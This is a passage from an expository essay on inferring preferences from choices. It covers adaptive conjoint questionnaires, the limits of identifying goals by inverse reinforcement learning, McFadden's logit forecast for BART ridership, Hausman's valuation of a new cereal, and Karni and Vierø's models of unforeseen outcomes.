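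When people only choose between products, some point always fits their answers, because each product on offer is the favourite at some point in the remaining region. A mistaken answer therefore never shows up as a contradiction. If the flat hunter clicks on the wrong flat in the first question, the questionnaire rules out her true point, and later answers can't restore it.

A wrong answer does more harm when the choice was clear. If her true weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the nearest point on the wrong side of the cut is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so later answers can still lead to a good estimate. If they are (0.05, 0.65, 0.3), the nearest point is (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), which puts the weight on commuting at little more than half its true value. But people are usually less likely to answer wrongly when the choice is clear.

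The 2004 method chooses its questions as if every answer were correct, but researchers can allow for errors when they estimate the weights afterwards. One standard way is hierarchical Bayes estimation, which treats choices as partly random and pulls each person's estimate towards those of the other respondents. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, also allowed for errors when choosing the questions, because errors in early answers affect all the later questions.

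Suppose, for example, that each of the flat hunter's answers has a 90% chance of being right. Her answers now change the probability of each part of the triangle without removing any of it:

| Part of the triangle | Area | Chance of her two answers | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits both answers | 1/4 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 75% |
| Fits only the first | 1/4 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 8% |
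| Fits only the second | 1/2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 17% |

The region that fits both answers is the same as before, but there is now a one in four chance that her true weights lie outside it. Later answers can raise or lower that chance, so one mistaken answer no longer permanently rules out her true weights.

### Simulated buyers and real executives

Toubia and colleagues tested the 2004 method on simulated buyers, whose true weights they knew. Each buyer answered 16 questions about products with four features. They compared the adaptive questionnaire with random questions, a fixed set, and a set tailored to the average buyer. The tailored set had an advantage because the simulation supplied data that would otherwise require a pilot survey. The table shows the typical error in the weights estimated by hierarchical Bayes, as a percentage of the average size of a weight.

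| Simulated buyers | Random | Fixed | Tailored to the average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 45% | 69% | 77% | 42% |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 60% | 82% | 61% | 57% |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 103% | 96% | 102% | 103% |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 89% | 90% | 88% | 93% |

When people answered accurately, the adaptive questions gave the best estimates, though only slightly better than random questions did. When answers were noisy, the adaptive questions had no advantage, and every method's error was about as large as the weights. Estimates from 16 questions were about 25% more accurate than estimates from 8, and 24 questions added only another 12%.

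They also tried using the analytic centre of each buyer's region as the estimate, which requires no information about other buyers. When answers were accurate and tastes varied, this reduced the adaptive questionnaire's error from 57% to 54%. Information about other buyers is less useful when tastes differ widely.

The field test was for a business school that wanted to redesign its executive programmes. The researchers described a programme by eight features, such as format, tuition fee and the age of the other students, which made 11,664 possible programmes. 354 people each answered 12 questions, choosing from four programmes each time. Of those who began this part of the survey, 95% finished it.

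The analytic centre fitted all the answers a person had already given, as the method guarantees, but predicted only about a quarter of the answers still to come, which is no better than guessing among four options. The designers wanted this, because an answer they could have predicted would have added no information. The test shows that the program can find questions whose answers it can't predict when used with real people, but not that its estimates were right. Nobody knew the executives' true weights, and the school needed a single method, so the researchers couldn't compare it with others.

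We can calculate how much 12 answers could reveal. If each leaves exactly a quarter of the region, all 12 leave one part in 4¹², or about 1 in 16.8 million. But eight features with three or four levels each require 18 separate weights. If the region shrinks equally in all 18 directions, its width in each direction falls only to

(1/4¹²)^(1/18) ≈ 0.40

of what it was. The questionnaire can rule out nearly all of the space and still leave each weight quite uncertain.

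The method also assumes that the person has a single point to find. The graduate who can't decide between law and music has a region instead, and further questions wouldn't make her preferences more definite. A questionnaire that forces her to choose will still narrow its estimate of them.

### What a finite set of choices can establish

The flat hunter's region shrinks quickly because we assumed a formula with only three weights. Without such a formula, an estimate can fit every answer a person gives and still be badly wrong, as Chambers and colleagues show in *Preference Identification*.

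Someone who always prefers more money will choose the larger amount whenever we ask her to compare two amounts between 1p and £1. Suppose we estimate that her utility is 1 for no money, falls to 0 at half a penny, and then rises steadily to 1 at £1. This estimate fits all her answers, because utility rises from half a penny upwards, but it implies that she is indifferent between £1 and nothing. Asking about smaller amounts doesn't help, because we can always move the dip below the smallest amount we asked about.

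The same trick works between any two amounts we have asked about. If the estimated utility swings up and down in all these gaps, it can fit every answer even as the estimates converge to total indifference with more questions. Chambers and colleagues prove that this can happen for any continuous preference the person might have. The problem would disappear if we could see her choices between all fractions of a pound, because only one continuous preference fits them all, but any finite number of answers leaves gaps.

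They also give conditions that close the gaps:

- Her preferences are continuous, so that small changes in the options don't abruptly reverse a strict preference.
- Her preferences are monotone, which means that they respect some ordering known in advance, such as "more of every good is better". This rules out the dips.
- The questions eventually include options as close as we like to every possible option, and compare every pair of the options they use.

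If the estimates satisfy the same requirements and fit all the answers so far, they converge to her true preferences, whichever one we pick at each stage. For options such as bundles of goods, we don't have to assume that she has such preferences. Either her answers eventually contradict every continuous and monotone preference, or the set of preferences that fit them shrinks towards a single one. The set shrinks as it did in the triangle, but without a formula for her utility.

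Monotonicity is a natural assumption about money but not about values in general. For example, Chambers and colleagues point out that we can't assume all parents rank schools in the same order. With lotteries, we don't need monotonicity. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), a later version of the work, shows that estimates also converge for anyone who maximises expected utility over a fixed list of prizes and is not indifferent among all of them. Expected utility changes in proportion to the probabilities, so it cannot dip between the lotteries we have asked about. The estimates converge to a point on the same sphere that Durand and colleagues use.

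Estimates of a person's preferences can converge even if the utilities that represent them don't. Successive estimates of a traveller's utilities for Paris, Rome and home could be (1, 0.7, 0), (10, 7, 0), (100, 70, 0) and so on. Each estimate represents the preferences correctly, but the numbers grow without limit. To make the utilities converge too, one has to choose their scale consistently. *Recovering utility* (2023) addresses this problem and allows for people who randomly depart from their preferences.

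### Random mistakes

Random mistakes do not prevent convergence. The 2019 version by Chambers and colleagues assumes that the pairs of options are random and that, more than half the time, the person chooses the option she prefers. The researcher picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of the person's answers. As the number of answers grows, the probability that this estimate is close to her true preference approaches 1. The researcher doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes, or on which questions. But the person must have a complete ranking, and pairs she is indifferent between must almost never come up.

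Convergence can be slow. For expected utility with d prizes, the number of answers that guarantees an error below η, except with probability δ, is at most of the order of

(1/η)^(8(d − 1) + 4k) × ln(1/δ)

where k describes how quickly her choices approach a coin toss as the options become closer in value. In the easiest case, k = 0, she is right at least, say, 60% of the time on every question. With three prizes, the exponent is then 16, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed number of answers by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With four prizes, it multiplies it by about 16.8 million. This is an upper limit, and a real study might need far fewer answers, especially if it chooses its questions well. But the formula gives a sense of how much weaker "the estimate converges" is than "a questionnaire will find it".

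### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The assumption that people choose what they prefer more than half the time rules out systematic mistakes, such as always taking the dessert one will regret. But people do make such mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn about someone's goals if we don't know in advance what mistakes she tends to make.

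Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to infer what people want from how they behave. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes her goals, and a "planner" p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R), and the computer has to infer both p and R from it. They assume that the computer already has data on what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add no information.

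In one example, a poker player, Alice, can call or fold. She has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have. But Bob has been betting very confidently, which suggests a very strong hand. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

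Suppose that she really wants money. The other explanations in the table fit this hand too, and some of them fit every other hand she could play:

| Her goal | How she decides | Does it fit all her other hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Win money | Goes by the cards and picks the better option | Yes |
| Let Bob win | Goes by his confidence and picks the better option | No |
| Let Bob win | Goes by the cards and always picks the worse option for her goal | Yes |
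| None | Calls on certain hands and folds on the rest, for no purpose | Yes |

More observation can rule out the explanation based on Bob's confidence. If Bob accidentally shows his cards and Alice sees that she will win, she calls, whereas she would fold if she wanted him to win. No hand can rule out the last two explanations, because they predict exactly what she does on every hand. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour.

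The mistake could harm anyone who acted on the wrong goal. Without any assumption about planners, anything a helper does will be at least half as bad as possible for some goal that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

The last two explanations of Alice's play look contrived, so it is natural to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A common rule halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so 20 extra digits make it about a million times less likely.

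By this measure, the explanation without a goal is among the simplest. Any explanation of Alice has to contain enough information to reproduce her play, so a program that does only that and adds "she wants nothing" is barely longer than the shortest possible explanation. We can also turn "wants money and chooses well" into "wants to lose money and chooses badly" by adding two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planner. The two programs are almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is right.

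A realistic explanation is probably longer than the explanation without a goal, because it must also specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove this, since nobody has a precise definition of a realistic explanation, but they point out how much detail it would need. For example, anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true explanation were the shortest, its exact opposite would be almost as short.

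Both results require a programming language in which the small changes, such as adding a minus sign, take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation of Alice has the shortest program, but only by knowing that explanation first. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting the program's running time still favours the explanation without a goal. Limiting only the complexity of the goal favours having no goal, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours a person who wants to do exactly what she does.

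### What an observer has to assume

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they are partly about what counts as a reasonable choice.

The assumption that people choose what they prefer more than half the time is an example. It rules out the Alice who always picks the worse option and the Alice who has no goal. With that assumption, Chambers and colleagues can recover a person's preferences without a detailed theory of her mistakes, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But the assumption is false wherever a bias leads someone to choose wrongly most of the time, and we can't tell from her choices alone where that happens.

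The flat hunter's questionnaire relies on a similar assumption. Suppose her true weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) but she always picks the flat she likes less. She would pick the quiet flat in both questions, and the program would calculate that quiet has at least half the total weight, although it matters least to her. A choice between two flats, one better in every way, would reveal the pattern, but the program avoids such questions because the answers should add no information.

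Another source of evidence is how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for Alice. One calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both call on this hand, but anyone who could read Alice's program would know which of the two she was running. To do the same with a real person, we would have to know what the signals in her brain stand for.

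Weaker assumptions may also be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method as promising. The method, later published by Rohin Shah and colleagues, starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational with random errors, then adjusts its model of her planning to fit her systematic mistakes. Because of this starting assumption, it is unlikely to end up modeling Alice as someone who always does the opposite of what she wants.

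Later research examined how much of a goal can be determined from data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave several common kinds of data unchanged. Some of these changes, such as a change of scale, leave the best plan the same, but others would alter it. The remaining uncertainty about the goal therefore matters unless all the goals that fit the data lead to the same action. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred goal is wrong. These results make the problem more precise, but inferring a goal still requires an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour.

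### Utilities fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) also fitted utility functions to choices, in this case those of language models. The researchers gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions and asked which they preferred. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they estimated an average utility and a spread for each outcome. For example, if two outcomes have averages 0.5 apart and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 69% of the time. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers then trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, with a language model playing members based on US census data. After training, the model agreed with the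 assembly more often, even on questions it had not been trained on.

A good fit shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another, but not that the model has the same priorities in other settings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how they presented survey questions changed the cultural values models expressed. If a model, like a person, is made to choose between two outcomes when it has no preference, a slight habit of favouring one wording can look like a small but consistent difference in utility.

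## A railway nobody had ridden, valued by its attributes

Once we know how much weight the flat hunter puts on quiet, commuting and space, we can calculate her utility for any flat, including one that nobody has built. The economist Kelvin Lancaster generalised this idea in 1966. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976), a reprint of the original article, people have preferences over the characteristics of goods instead of the goods themselves, and each good has several characteristics in fixed proportions. LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* gives the example of a shopper who wants half a gallon of orange juice for its vitamin C, potassium and sweet, tart taste.

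If Lancaster is right, many new products are only new combinations of familiar attributes. The first traveller's row, (1, 0.7, 0), had no entry for Lisbon because each entry was for a particular place. If she valued every holiday by its cost, weather and food, and we knew how much weight she gave each, we could work out a utility for Lisbon from a description of it.

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway around San Francisco, gave economists a chance to test this on a large scale. It was the first regional rapid transit system to open in the United States in 50 years, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Transportation and Travel Impacts of BART* (1976). Service began in September 1972, and the last link opened two years later. Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley who later won a Nobel Prize, set out to forecast how many commuters would use BART.

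### Scoring a train before it runs

Planners at the time relied on "gravity models", which McFadden (2002) describes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. These models divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. They are of little use for predicting the effect of a new railway. McFadden, whose team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel", instead modelled the choices of individual commuters.

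He used what economists now call the logit model. It divides a person's utility for each way of getting to work into two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

V is a weighted sum of attributes that the researcher can measure, such as cost and walking time. The other part, ε, covers everything else, and the researcher treats it as random. One commuter may like to read on the bus, while another needs her car at lunchtime. Each person takes the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent of one another and follow a certain bell-like curve, called the extreme value distribution, the probability that she chooses option i is

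P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) ÷ (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ))

Suppose that each minute of riding lowers a commuter's utility by 0.03, each minute of walking or waiting by 0.06, and each dollar of cost by 0.3. These weights are invented, but a researcher could estimate real ones from people's choices between cars and buses. Although the train in the last row doesn't exist yet, engineers know how fast it will run and where the stations will be.

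| | Riding | Walking | Waiting | Cost | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 min | 5 min | 0 min | $5 | −3.0 |
| Bus | 50 min | 10 min | 10 min | $2 | −3.3 |
| Train | 30 min | 20 min | 5 min | $4 | −3.6 |

The train's score is −(30 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.3) = −3.6. Before the train opens, the formula predicts that 57% of commuters drive and 43% take the bus. Adding a third term, e^(−3.6), changes the predicted shares to 44% for the car, 32% for the bus and 24% for the train, although nobody has ever chosen the train or turned it down.

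Adding the same constant to every V leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling every V changes them. Without the train, doubling would raise the car's share from 57% to 65%. The weights therefore rank the attributes and also measure how much the attributes matter compared with everything in the random part.

### The forecast and the four people who walked

Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977) reports how the method performed. Train fitted a logit model to the choices 771 commuters made before BART was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car and 164 took the bus. All the commuters shared one set of weights, unlike the flat hunter, who had her own, but the model allowed for differences in such things as income and the number of cars in the household.

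Train expressed the value of time as a percentage of a person's wage. Commuters would give up about 24 minutes' pay to avoid a 10-minute walk and 23 minutes' pay to avoid 10 minutes in a car, but only 9 minutes' pay to avoid 10 minutes on a bus. Train suggested that commuters minded time in a car more than time on a bus, even though cars are more comfortable, because driving in rush-hour traffic is more tiring than sitting on a bus. The model also had a constant for each way of travelling, which covered the average effect of everything the measured attributes left out, including discomforts of the bus that don't depend on the length of the ride.

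Nobody could estimate a constant for BART in advance. Train had to assume one, so he treated walking to BART like walking to a bus, and driving to BART like driving to a bus. He then compared the model's predictions with what a sample of commuters did after BART opened.

| Journeys to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, leaving out walking to BART | Actual, leaving out walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
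| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to a BART station, but only four people (0.6%) did. Train removed those four from the sample, dropped the option from the model, and recalculated the shares, which are shown in the last two columns.

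The forecast is famous for its accuracy, but that accuracy depends on leaving out the people who walked to BART. McFadden contrasts an official forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips with his own team's 6.3% and the actual 6.2%, and calls the team "spot on". All his figures match the ones Train obtained when he excluded those people. With every option included, the model predicted 12.3%, which was almost twice the actual share and closer to the official forecast.

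Leaving an option out is a legitimate way to test the rest of the model. In the logit formula, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing any two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so the model makes a definite prediction about people who don't walk to BART. But a planner in 1972 could not have known which option to leave out.

Even after adjustment, the model predicted about 22% too many bus passengers and put the share driving alone four percentage points too low. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained roughly 635 people, and the 6.2% represents about 39 of them. Chance alone would typically shift a share based on so few people by about one percentage point, so an error of only a tenth of a point was partly luck. McFadden concedes that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons", because the team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk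 to public transport and their use of buses.

### Red buses and blue buses

One possible cause of the error is a well-known flaw in the logit formula, which Bierlaire illustrates in *Nested logit models*. A car and a bus take equally long to reach work, and the model assigns half of the commuters to each. Then the bus company paints some of its buses blue and leaves the others red. If we count red and blue buses as separate options, all three options have the same V, so the model assigns a third of the commuters to each, and the car's share falls from half to a third even though only the paint has changed.

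A sensible forecast would leave the car with half and give a quarter to each colour of bus. The model goes wrong because it assumes that the random parts are independent. Someone who dislikes buses for reasons the researcher can't see will dislike both colours equally, but the formula treats the second colour as another chance that she will like a bus.

The fixed ratio between options, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes this. In the invented example, the car has 1.35 times as many users as the bus both before and after the train opens. If the train resembles the bus in ways nobody measured, it should take more of its passengers from the bus than the fixed ratio implies. But the same property makes it easy to add a new option, because we only have to add one term to the sum. According to *Logit* (2009), a textbook chapter, Duncan Luce originally derived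 the formula from this property in 1959.

A common remedy is to group similar options. In a "nested" logit model, a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how independent the random parts are within a group. With the red and blue buses in one group, the car's share is

1 ÷ (1 + 2^λ)

If λ is 1, the buses are as different from each other as either is from the car, and the car's share is 1/3. As λ approaches 0, the buses become identical and the car's share approaches 1/2. At λ = 0.5, it is 41%. The modeller must decide which group a new option belongs to before anyone has used it, so the remedy depends on a judgement about similarity that the attributes don't provide.

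Train checked whether this flaw explained the BART error. He fitted two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The original model had overestimated public transport use by 37%, and the new models overestimated it by 35% and 22%. Train concluded that the flaw was not a primary cause but might have contributed. The better model removed about two-fifths of the excess, so the contribution may not have been small.

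### An attribute that cars and buses never had

The method can also fail when a new option has an attribute that none of the old ones had. Suppose the invented train runs through a long tunnel under the sea, and no car or bus route does. We could add a term to V with a weight w for using the tunnel, but this term is zero for every car and bus journey, so any value of w fits the earlier choices equally well.

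The forecast depends heavily on w. If w is 0, the train gets 24% of commuters, as before. If people dislike the tunnel and w is −1, the train gets 10%. If they enjoy it and w is 1, the train gets 46%. Asking more people about cars and buses would improve the estimates of the other weights but leave w unknown. In the space of possible weights, the commuters' choices so far narrow down their preferences only to a line in the direction of w.

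Something like this seems to have happened with BART. Train refitted the model to choices people made after the railway opened. He first tested whether commuters valued familiar attributes differently on BART. For example, the walk might be less pleasant because car parks surround many of its stations. He found no significant differences for walking time, riding time or two kinds of waiting time. But the constant for walking to BART, which he had assumed was equal to the one for walking to a bus, was significantly lower, so something missing from the model put people off. The constant gives the size of the effect but doesn't identify the attribute, and only four people in the sample walked to BART, so there was little evidence for working out what it was.

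The remaining errors seem to have come from faulty data. Train's team took the 1975 transport network from a computer simulation of the network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. Average walking times to the bus were 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample, although the bus system had hardly changed. This would explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers. Train called these conclusions tentative because the team was still recalculating the data by hand.

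McCarthy (1982) later tested a similar model on separate surveys from before and after BART's opening, and found that the earlier weights still applied. Once updated to include BART, the model also predicted choices fairly well. These results suggest that commuters' weights for time and money are stable enough to carry over to a new railway, and that the difficulty is in predicting how commuters will respond to whatever is distinctive about it.

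The conjoint questionnaires can ask people about options that don't exist yet. McFadden thinks well-structured hypothetical choices help because they reveal how people perceive a new product. Perception matters even for familiar attributes. For example, drivers respond more to parking charges than to their car's depreciation, so a model that treats the two costs alike will misjudge how drivers respond.

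### What a new cereal is worth

Economists calculating the cost of living need to know how much better off a new product makes people, which a forecast of how many will choose it doesn't measure. They need this because a new product can make people better off even if no price falls. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a product that doesn't exist yet as one that is too expensive for anybody to buy. Its "virtual price" is the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. When the product appears, it is as if its price had fallen from the virtual price to the price in the shops. Someone who would have paid $5 for a packet and gets it for $3.50 gains $1.50, and the total of such gains is the consumer surplus.

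Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied this to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal General Mills introduced in 1989. The company already sold plain and honey-nut Cheerios, so one might expect another flavour to add very little.

Jerry Hausman rejected the attribute approach for this purpose. He doubted he could describe the cereal by its attributes, except perhaps by the volume of apples and cinnamon. He had once tried to explain people's choices among French champagnes this way, and bubble content never came out as significant. He also argued that logit models greatly overvalue new products, for the same reason they mishandle the blue bus.

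We can see how large this effect is from the logit formula. The average utility of a person's best option is, apart from a constant,

ln(e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ))

Adding the invented train raises this by 0.274. Since a dollar is worth 0.3, the average commuter gains about 91 cents a trip. But when the choices are a car and an equally good red bus, adding a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color raises it by ln(3/2), or 0.405. In the model, that is worth $1.35 a trip, more than the train.

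Hausman used supermarket records from seven American cities over 137 weeks, rather than attributes, to estimate how each brand's sales responded to its own price and its rivals' prices. This method allows some brands to be closer substitutes than others, but it needs sales figures, so nobody could have used it before the cereal went on sale. He estimated a virtual price of $7.14 a pound, compared with an average price of $3.48, and a consumer surplus of $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per person in the United States.

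Shoppers in the data never faced a price as high as $7.14, so Hausman had to extend the demand curve beyond the prices he had observed. He calculated a more cautious figure by continuing the curve as a straight line from the average price, which put the virtual price between $5.55 and $5.94. He also tried a common formula that, like the logit model, treats all brands as equally different from one another. With that formula, some demand remains at every price, so the virtual price is infinite. Applied to the same sales records, it gave a surplus about three times as large.

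Brands introduced within the previous ten years accounted for about a quarter of cereal sales. If other new brands were worth as much to shoppers as Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, the official price index for cereal would be about 25% too high because it left out their benefits. But a company that adds a brand can raise the prices of its existing ones, since some of the customers it loses will buy the new brand. When Hausman allowed for this, the estimated annual gain from the cereal fell to $66.8 million and the error in the index to about 20%.

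In a comment published with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan doubted that a "me, too" product could be worth so much. His main objection was that Hausman's method could confuse cause and effect. Suppose an advertising campaign makes a cereal more popular and shops raise its price. Sales and price rise together, so shoppers seem hardly to mind paying more. To avoid this mistake, Hausman used price movements in other cities to isolate changes due to costs, assuming that surges in demand are local. But advertising campaigns and fads are often national. If they raise demand and prices in every city at once, the method makes shoppers seem less willing to switch brands than they are. The estimated demand curve is then too steep, and both the virtual price and the surplus are too high.

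Bresnahan also disputed Hausman's assumption that rival companies would keep their prices the same. A new competitor usually makes them cut prices, which would add to shoppers' gains. So although Bresnahan's other objection implies that Hausman's figure is too high, the figure may also leave out this benefit. Bresnahan offered no estimate of his own and considered the value of the new cereal an unsolved puzzle, even though shoppers had been buying it for years.

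## A medicine with an unknown side effect, and outcomes nobody has imagined

Daniel McFadden's team could score BART before it opened because they already knew its main attributes. A patient choosing a newly approved medicine may worry about a side effect that nobody can describe, which leaves no attributes to score. She can still take the possibility into account, because she knows that medicines have had unexpected side effects before.

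Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, work out what her preferences might then look like. They add a catch-all outcome, x, to her list, meaning "none of the outcomes listed". It may stand for one undiscovered outcome, many, or none.

### Nine ways two medicines can turn out

In this example, two medicines treat the same condition, such as high cholesterol. Doctors have used the old one for some time. The new one did better in tests, but regulators have only just approved it. Each medicine could succeed, fail, or do something nobody has thought of. A "state" specifies what each medicine would do if the patient took it, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states.

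| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | x | x | success | failure | x |
| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | x | x | x |
| Fully describable? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

In s7, for example, the old medicine would work and the new one would have some effect that is not on the list.

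To measure how much the patient values an outcome, we have to offer it to her in a bet, and Karni and Vierø require that whoever offers a bet be able to deliver what it promises. They therefore allow bets that promise x in s5 to s9, where something new turns up, because someone can tell her in advance "whatever it is, you will get it" and then keep the promise. They rule out bets that promise x in s1 to s4, because nothing new turns up in those states and nobody could deliver x.

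So nobody can offer her x for certain. Adding "something else" to an ordinary list of outcomes would hide the problem, because the standard theory assumes she can compare getting any outcome for certain with any lottery.

### Fear and excitement

We can still measure her attitude to x if we hold fixed what she gets in the four fully describable states and vary only the other five. Give success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Suppose that, if something new turns up, she would be just as happy with failure as with a lottery that has a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of the new thing. Then

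0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × u(x) = 0

so u(x) is −3. One of Karni and Vierø's axioms requires her answer to be the same whatever she would get in the four describable states. Given that axiom and more familiar ones, her preferences determine u(x) as firmly as they determine the utility of Rome.

The number can decide which medicine she takes. Suppose she is sure that the old medicine has no surprises left, which rules out s5, s6 and s9. Her probabilities for the remaining states, which are invented here, are 45% for s1, 25% for s2, 10% each for s3 and s4, 6% for s7 and 4% for s8. The old medicine succeeds in s1, s3 and s7, so its expected utility is 0.61. The new one succeeds in s1 and s2 and has an unknown effect in s7 and s8, so its expected utility is

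0.70 + 0.10 × u(x)

She should take the new medicine if u(x) is above −0.9. If u(x) is −3, the new medicine's expected utility is only 0.40, so she should stay on the old one.

An observer could infer from her choices that she has an unlisted outcome in mind. Suppose we offer her a bet that gives her the good result if the new medicine would succeed and the bad result if it would fail, and a similar bet on the old medicine. If she recognised only success and failure, each bet would be equivalent to taking the medicine. But she prefers the bet on the new medicine, which is more likely to succeed, and then takes the old one. Karni and Vierø point out that these choices make sense together only if she thinks the medicines could have an outcome other than success or failure.

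Karni and Vierø interpret u(x) as the decision-maker's attitude to the unknown. On a common scale where failure is 0 and success is 1, people with a lower u(x) fear discovery more, and those with a high one may even be excited by it. The number does not measure the worth of whatever is discovered. Karni and Vierø's examples of once unimaginable discoveries include both HIV and the structure of DNA. Before anyone had thought of them, both fell under "none of the above", and no single number could have been the right value for both.

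The patient may still have reasons for her number. Most people would expect an unforeseen effect of a medicine to be unwelcome, which supports a low value for x. But that expectation gives her little reason to choose −3 over −1, and in the example above that choice matters more than a few percentage points in the chance of success.

Simon Grant and John Quiggin make stronger assumptions. In their model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, a favourable surprise is better than every known outcome and an unfavourable one is worse than all of them. In Karni and Vierø's theory, x can also fall between success and failure. However, a single x gives the patient the same attitude to every unknown, although she might dread an unknown side effect and look forward to unknown discoveries in astronomy. Vierø has since developed a model that keeps the expected-utility structure but allows a person to have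 different attitudes to unknowns she perceives differently.

### When the side effect gets a name

Suppose doctors discover that the new medicine can lower a patient's cholesterol but take away her sense of smell. Philosophers and economists call this "awareness growth", because people now consider a possibility that their earlier list left out. The list now has three outcomes, and the catch-all means "none of these three".

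There are now 4 × 4 = 16 states. The four that were fully describable do not change. State s7 splits in two, because the new medicine's unknown effect might be the loss of smell or something still undescribed. States s5, s6 and s8 split in the same way, and s9 splits into four. Nine of the sixteen states are now fully describable.

Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities, can remove possibilities that the evidence has ruled out but can't add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding them that preserves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities.

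The simplest case has one medicine and no catch-all. The patient gives success a probability of 0.6 and failure 0.4. She then learns that loss of smell is possible and gives it 0.10. That leaves 0.90 for the other two, which they share in the old proportions:

success: 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54
failure: 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36

Success is still one and a half times as likely as failure. If she later learns that loss of smell can't happen, ordinary Bayesian updating divides the remaining probabilities by 0.90 and returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule has its name.

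The rule doesn't explain where the 0.10 comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair reply, but the patient still can't work out from the rule alone how worried to be about her sense of smell.

Once the catch-all is on the list, she also has to decide how likely further surprises are. Karni and Vierø allow that chance to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. Explorers who mapped a new part of the Earth left less of it to discover, but the discovery of atoms showed scientists that they knew less than they had thought. Suppose the patient had given 90% to the four describable states and 10% to the rest. If she now gives 10% to states in which the loss of smell is the only surprise, and still gives 10% to states with something undescribed, the original four fall to a total of 80%.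 Each loses a ninth of its probability, so s1 goes from 45% to 40%. Vierø's *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (2021) extends the theory to decisions over many periods, in which people may expect to make one discovery after another.

### When a discovery is also evidence

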